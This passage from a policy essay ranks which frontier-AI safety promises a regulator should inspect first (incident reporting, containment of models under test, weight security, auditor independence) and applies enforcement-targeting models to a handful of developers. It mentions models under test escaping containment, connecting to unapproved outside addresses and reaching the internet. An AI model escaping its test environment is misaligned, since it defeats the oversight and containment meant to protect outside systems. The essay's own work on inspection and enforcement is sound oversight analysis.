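An agency also has to choose which promises to check. The table ranks four of them, with 1 meaning the greatest harm, the easiest check or the firmest legal basis.

| Promise | Possible harm from a breach | Ease of checking | Legal basis, December 2026 | Suggested order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report incidents | 3: others can't protect themselves | 2: compare logs with the reports filed | 1: explicit duties in the EU and California, though California's definition is narrow | 1 |
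| Contain models under test | 2: attacks on outside systems, possibly by many agents at once | 3: try a forbidden connection and sample the logs | 3: lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers testing; California relies on the company's own framework | 2 |
| Protect model weights | 1: nobody can take back a stolen copy | 4: a register is easy to check, but resistance to a foreign spy agency isn't | 2: the AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity; California requires a framework that covers unreleased weights | 3 |
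| Use an independent auditor | 4: mostly indirect, by hiding other failures | 1: read the contract and ownership records | 4: mainly deception law until Illinois' audit duty starts in 2028 | 4 |

The legal duties in the table are facts, but how they are ranked is a judgement. So are the rankings for ease of checking, which are based on what records an inspector would need. The harm rankings are the least certain, because nobody has good data on what a stolen frontier model or a large escape would cost. The suggested order gives extra weight to the failures of 2026, which mostly involved containment and reporting, so it isn't a sum of the other columns.

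Incident reporting comes first partly because checking it also tests containment. Suppose an inspector picks 50 tests at random, searches their logs for connections to addresses the developer hadn't approved, and finds three. The company reported the first, never noticed the second, and discussed the third internally but didn't report it. Reporting the first might earn the company a lower penalty, while missing the second shows that it needs better monitoring. Withholding the third is a reason to move the company to the watched group. The White House task force also treats reporting as a central priority, according to MeriTalk.

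The case for putting weight protection third is weaker because it depends on how much harm inspections can prevent. Suppose a serious failure of weight protection has a 5% chance and would do 1,000 units of harm, while a serious containment failure has a 30% chance and would do 200. Without inspections, the expected harm is 50 units from weight protection failures and 60 from containment failures. If inspections could prevent 10% of the harm from weight protection failures and half the harm from containment failures, checking weight protection would prevent 5 units of harm and checking containment would prevent 30. But if inspections could prevent 60% of the harm from weight protection failures, checking either one would prevent 30 units.

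These numbers are invented, but they show what the order depends on. An agency that can borrow experienced attackers from an intelligence service should probably check the security of weights as early as it checks containment. An agency with only lawyers and general auditors could still compare the register with the servers, but would learn little about whether a determined spy could get in.

Auditor independence comes last because a dependent auditor usually does harm by missing some other problem. It also takes little time to check, so an agency could read all six signatories' audit contracts while its engineers work on the logs. The check is still necessary. Johnston, writing about companies' environmental and safety reports, points out that companies have reason to hide bad news, and that hiring a private certifier only raises the question of why anyone should believe the certifier. For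 the Accord, officials could ask how much of the auditor's income comes from the company, who can dismiss the auditor, and whether the auditor chose which logs to examine.

### Six companies and no second chance

Harrington's scheme helps an agency that has many companies and few inspectors. If the example had six companies instead of ten, four audits would give each company a two-in-three chance of being audited. The expected cost of a breach would be 13.3, so equal auditing would be enough and the agency wouldn't need two groups. There are so few frontier developers that a regulator can visit all of them every year and use sampling only to choose which tests to check inside each company.

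This also removes much of the disagreement about whether to start with signatories. An agency could visit the six companies that signed the Accord and any non-signatory with a comparable model. It could then spend longer at companies with unexplained incidents or poor records.

But the example's fine of 20 is large compared with the cost of complying, and a real developer's fine may not be. Suppose proper isolation would delay a launch and cost a company $50 million. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so the company would still save money by skipping isolation, even if it were sure to be fined for one violation. The AI Act allows a fine of up to €1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of €50 billion, and a 4% chance of that fine is an expected cost of €60 million. The Commission might never impose the maximum, but it can threaten a fine large enough to affect the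 company's decision.

Because the industry is small, inspectors will get to know the same few security teams and may hope to work for them later. Several regulators may question the same two companies while nobody visits a third. According to Uuk, the Commission's Henna Virkkunen has warned that incidents like the attack on Hugging Face are often international and likely to recur. Regulators could divide the work, with one inspecting test networks and another the security of model weights, and share their findings as far as confidentiality rules allow.

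Irreversible harm is harder to deal with, because in Harrington's scheme a company moves to the watched group after it breaks a rule. If the first breach lets someone copy the weights of a dangerous model, closer monitoring afterwards won't undo the copying. Penalties also do little about honest mistakes. Meta's model got onto the internet because an outside firm had misconfigured the test, and the threat of a larger fine might not have prevented that.

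Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, describes a variant in which an agency moves firms into the watched group at random, without waiting for a breach, and lets them out only after an inspection finds them in compliance. She showed that this needs fewer inspections than Harrington's version. An AI regulator could pick two developers at random each quarter and examine them closely, whatever their record. Blameless companies would sometimes be inspected, but a clean result would release them.

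Random selection could miss the most dangerous tests. An agency could ask developers for notice before they test a model's ability to attack networks with its safeguards switched off, and send an engineer beforehand to check whether the test network can reach outside addresses. If the engineer can reach one, the model might too, and the company can close the connection before anyone gets hurt. In the United States, officials would mostly need companies to agree to this, because no federal law clearly lets them delay a test.
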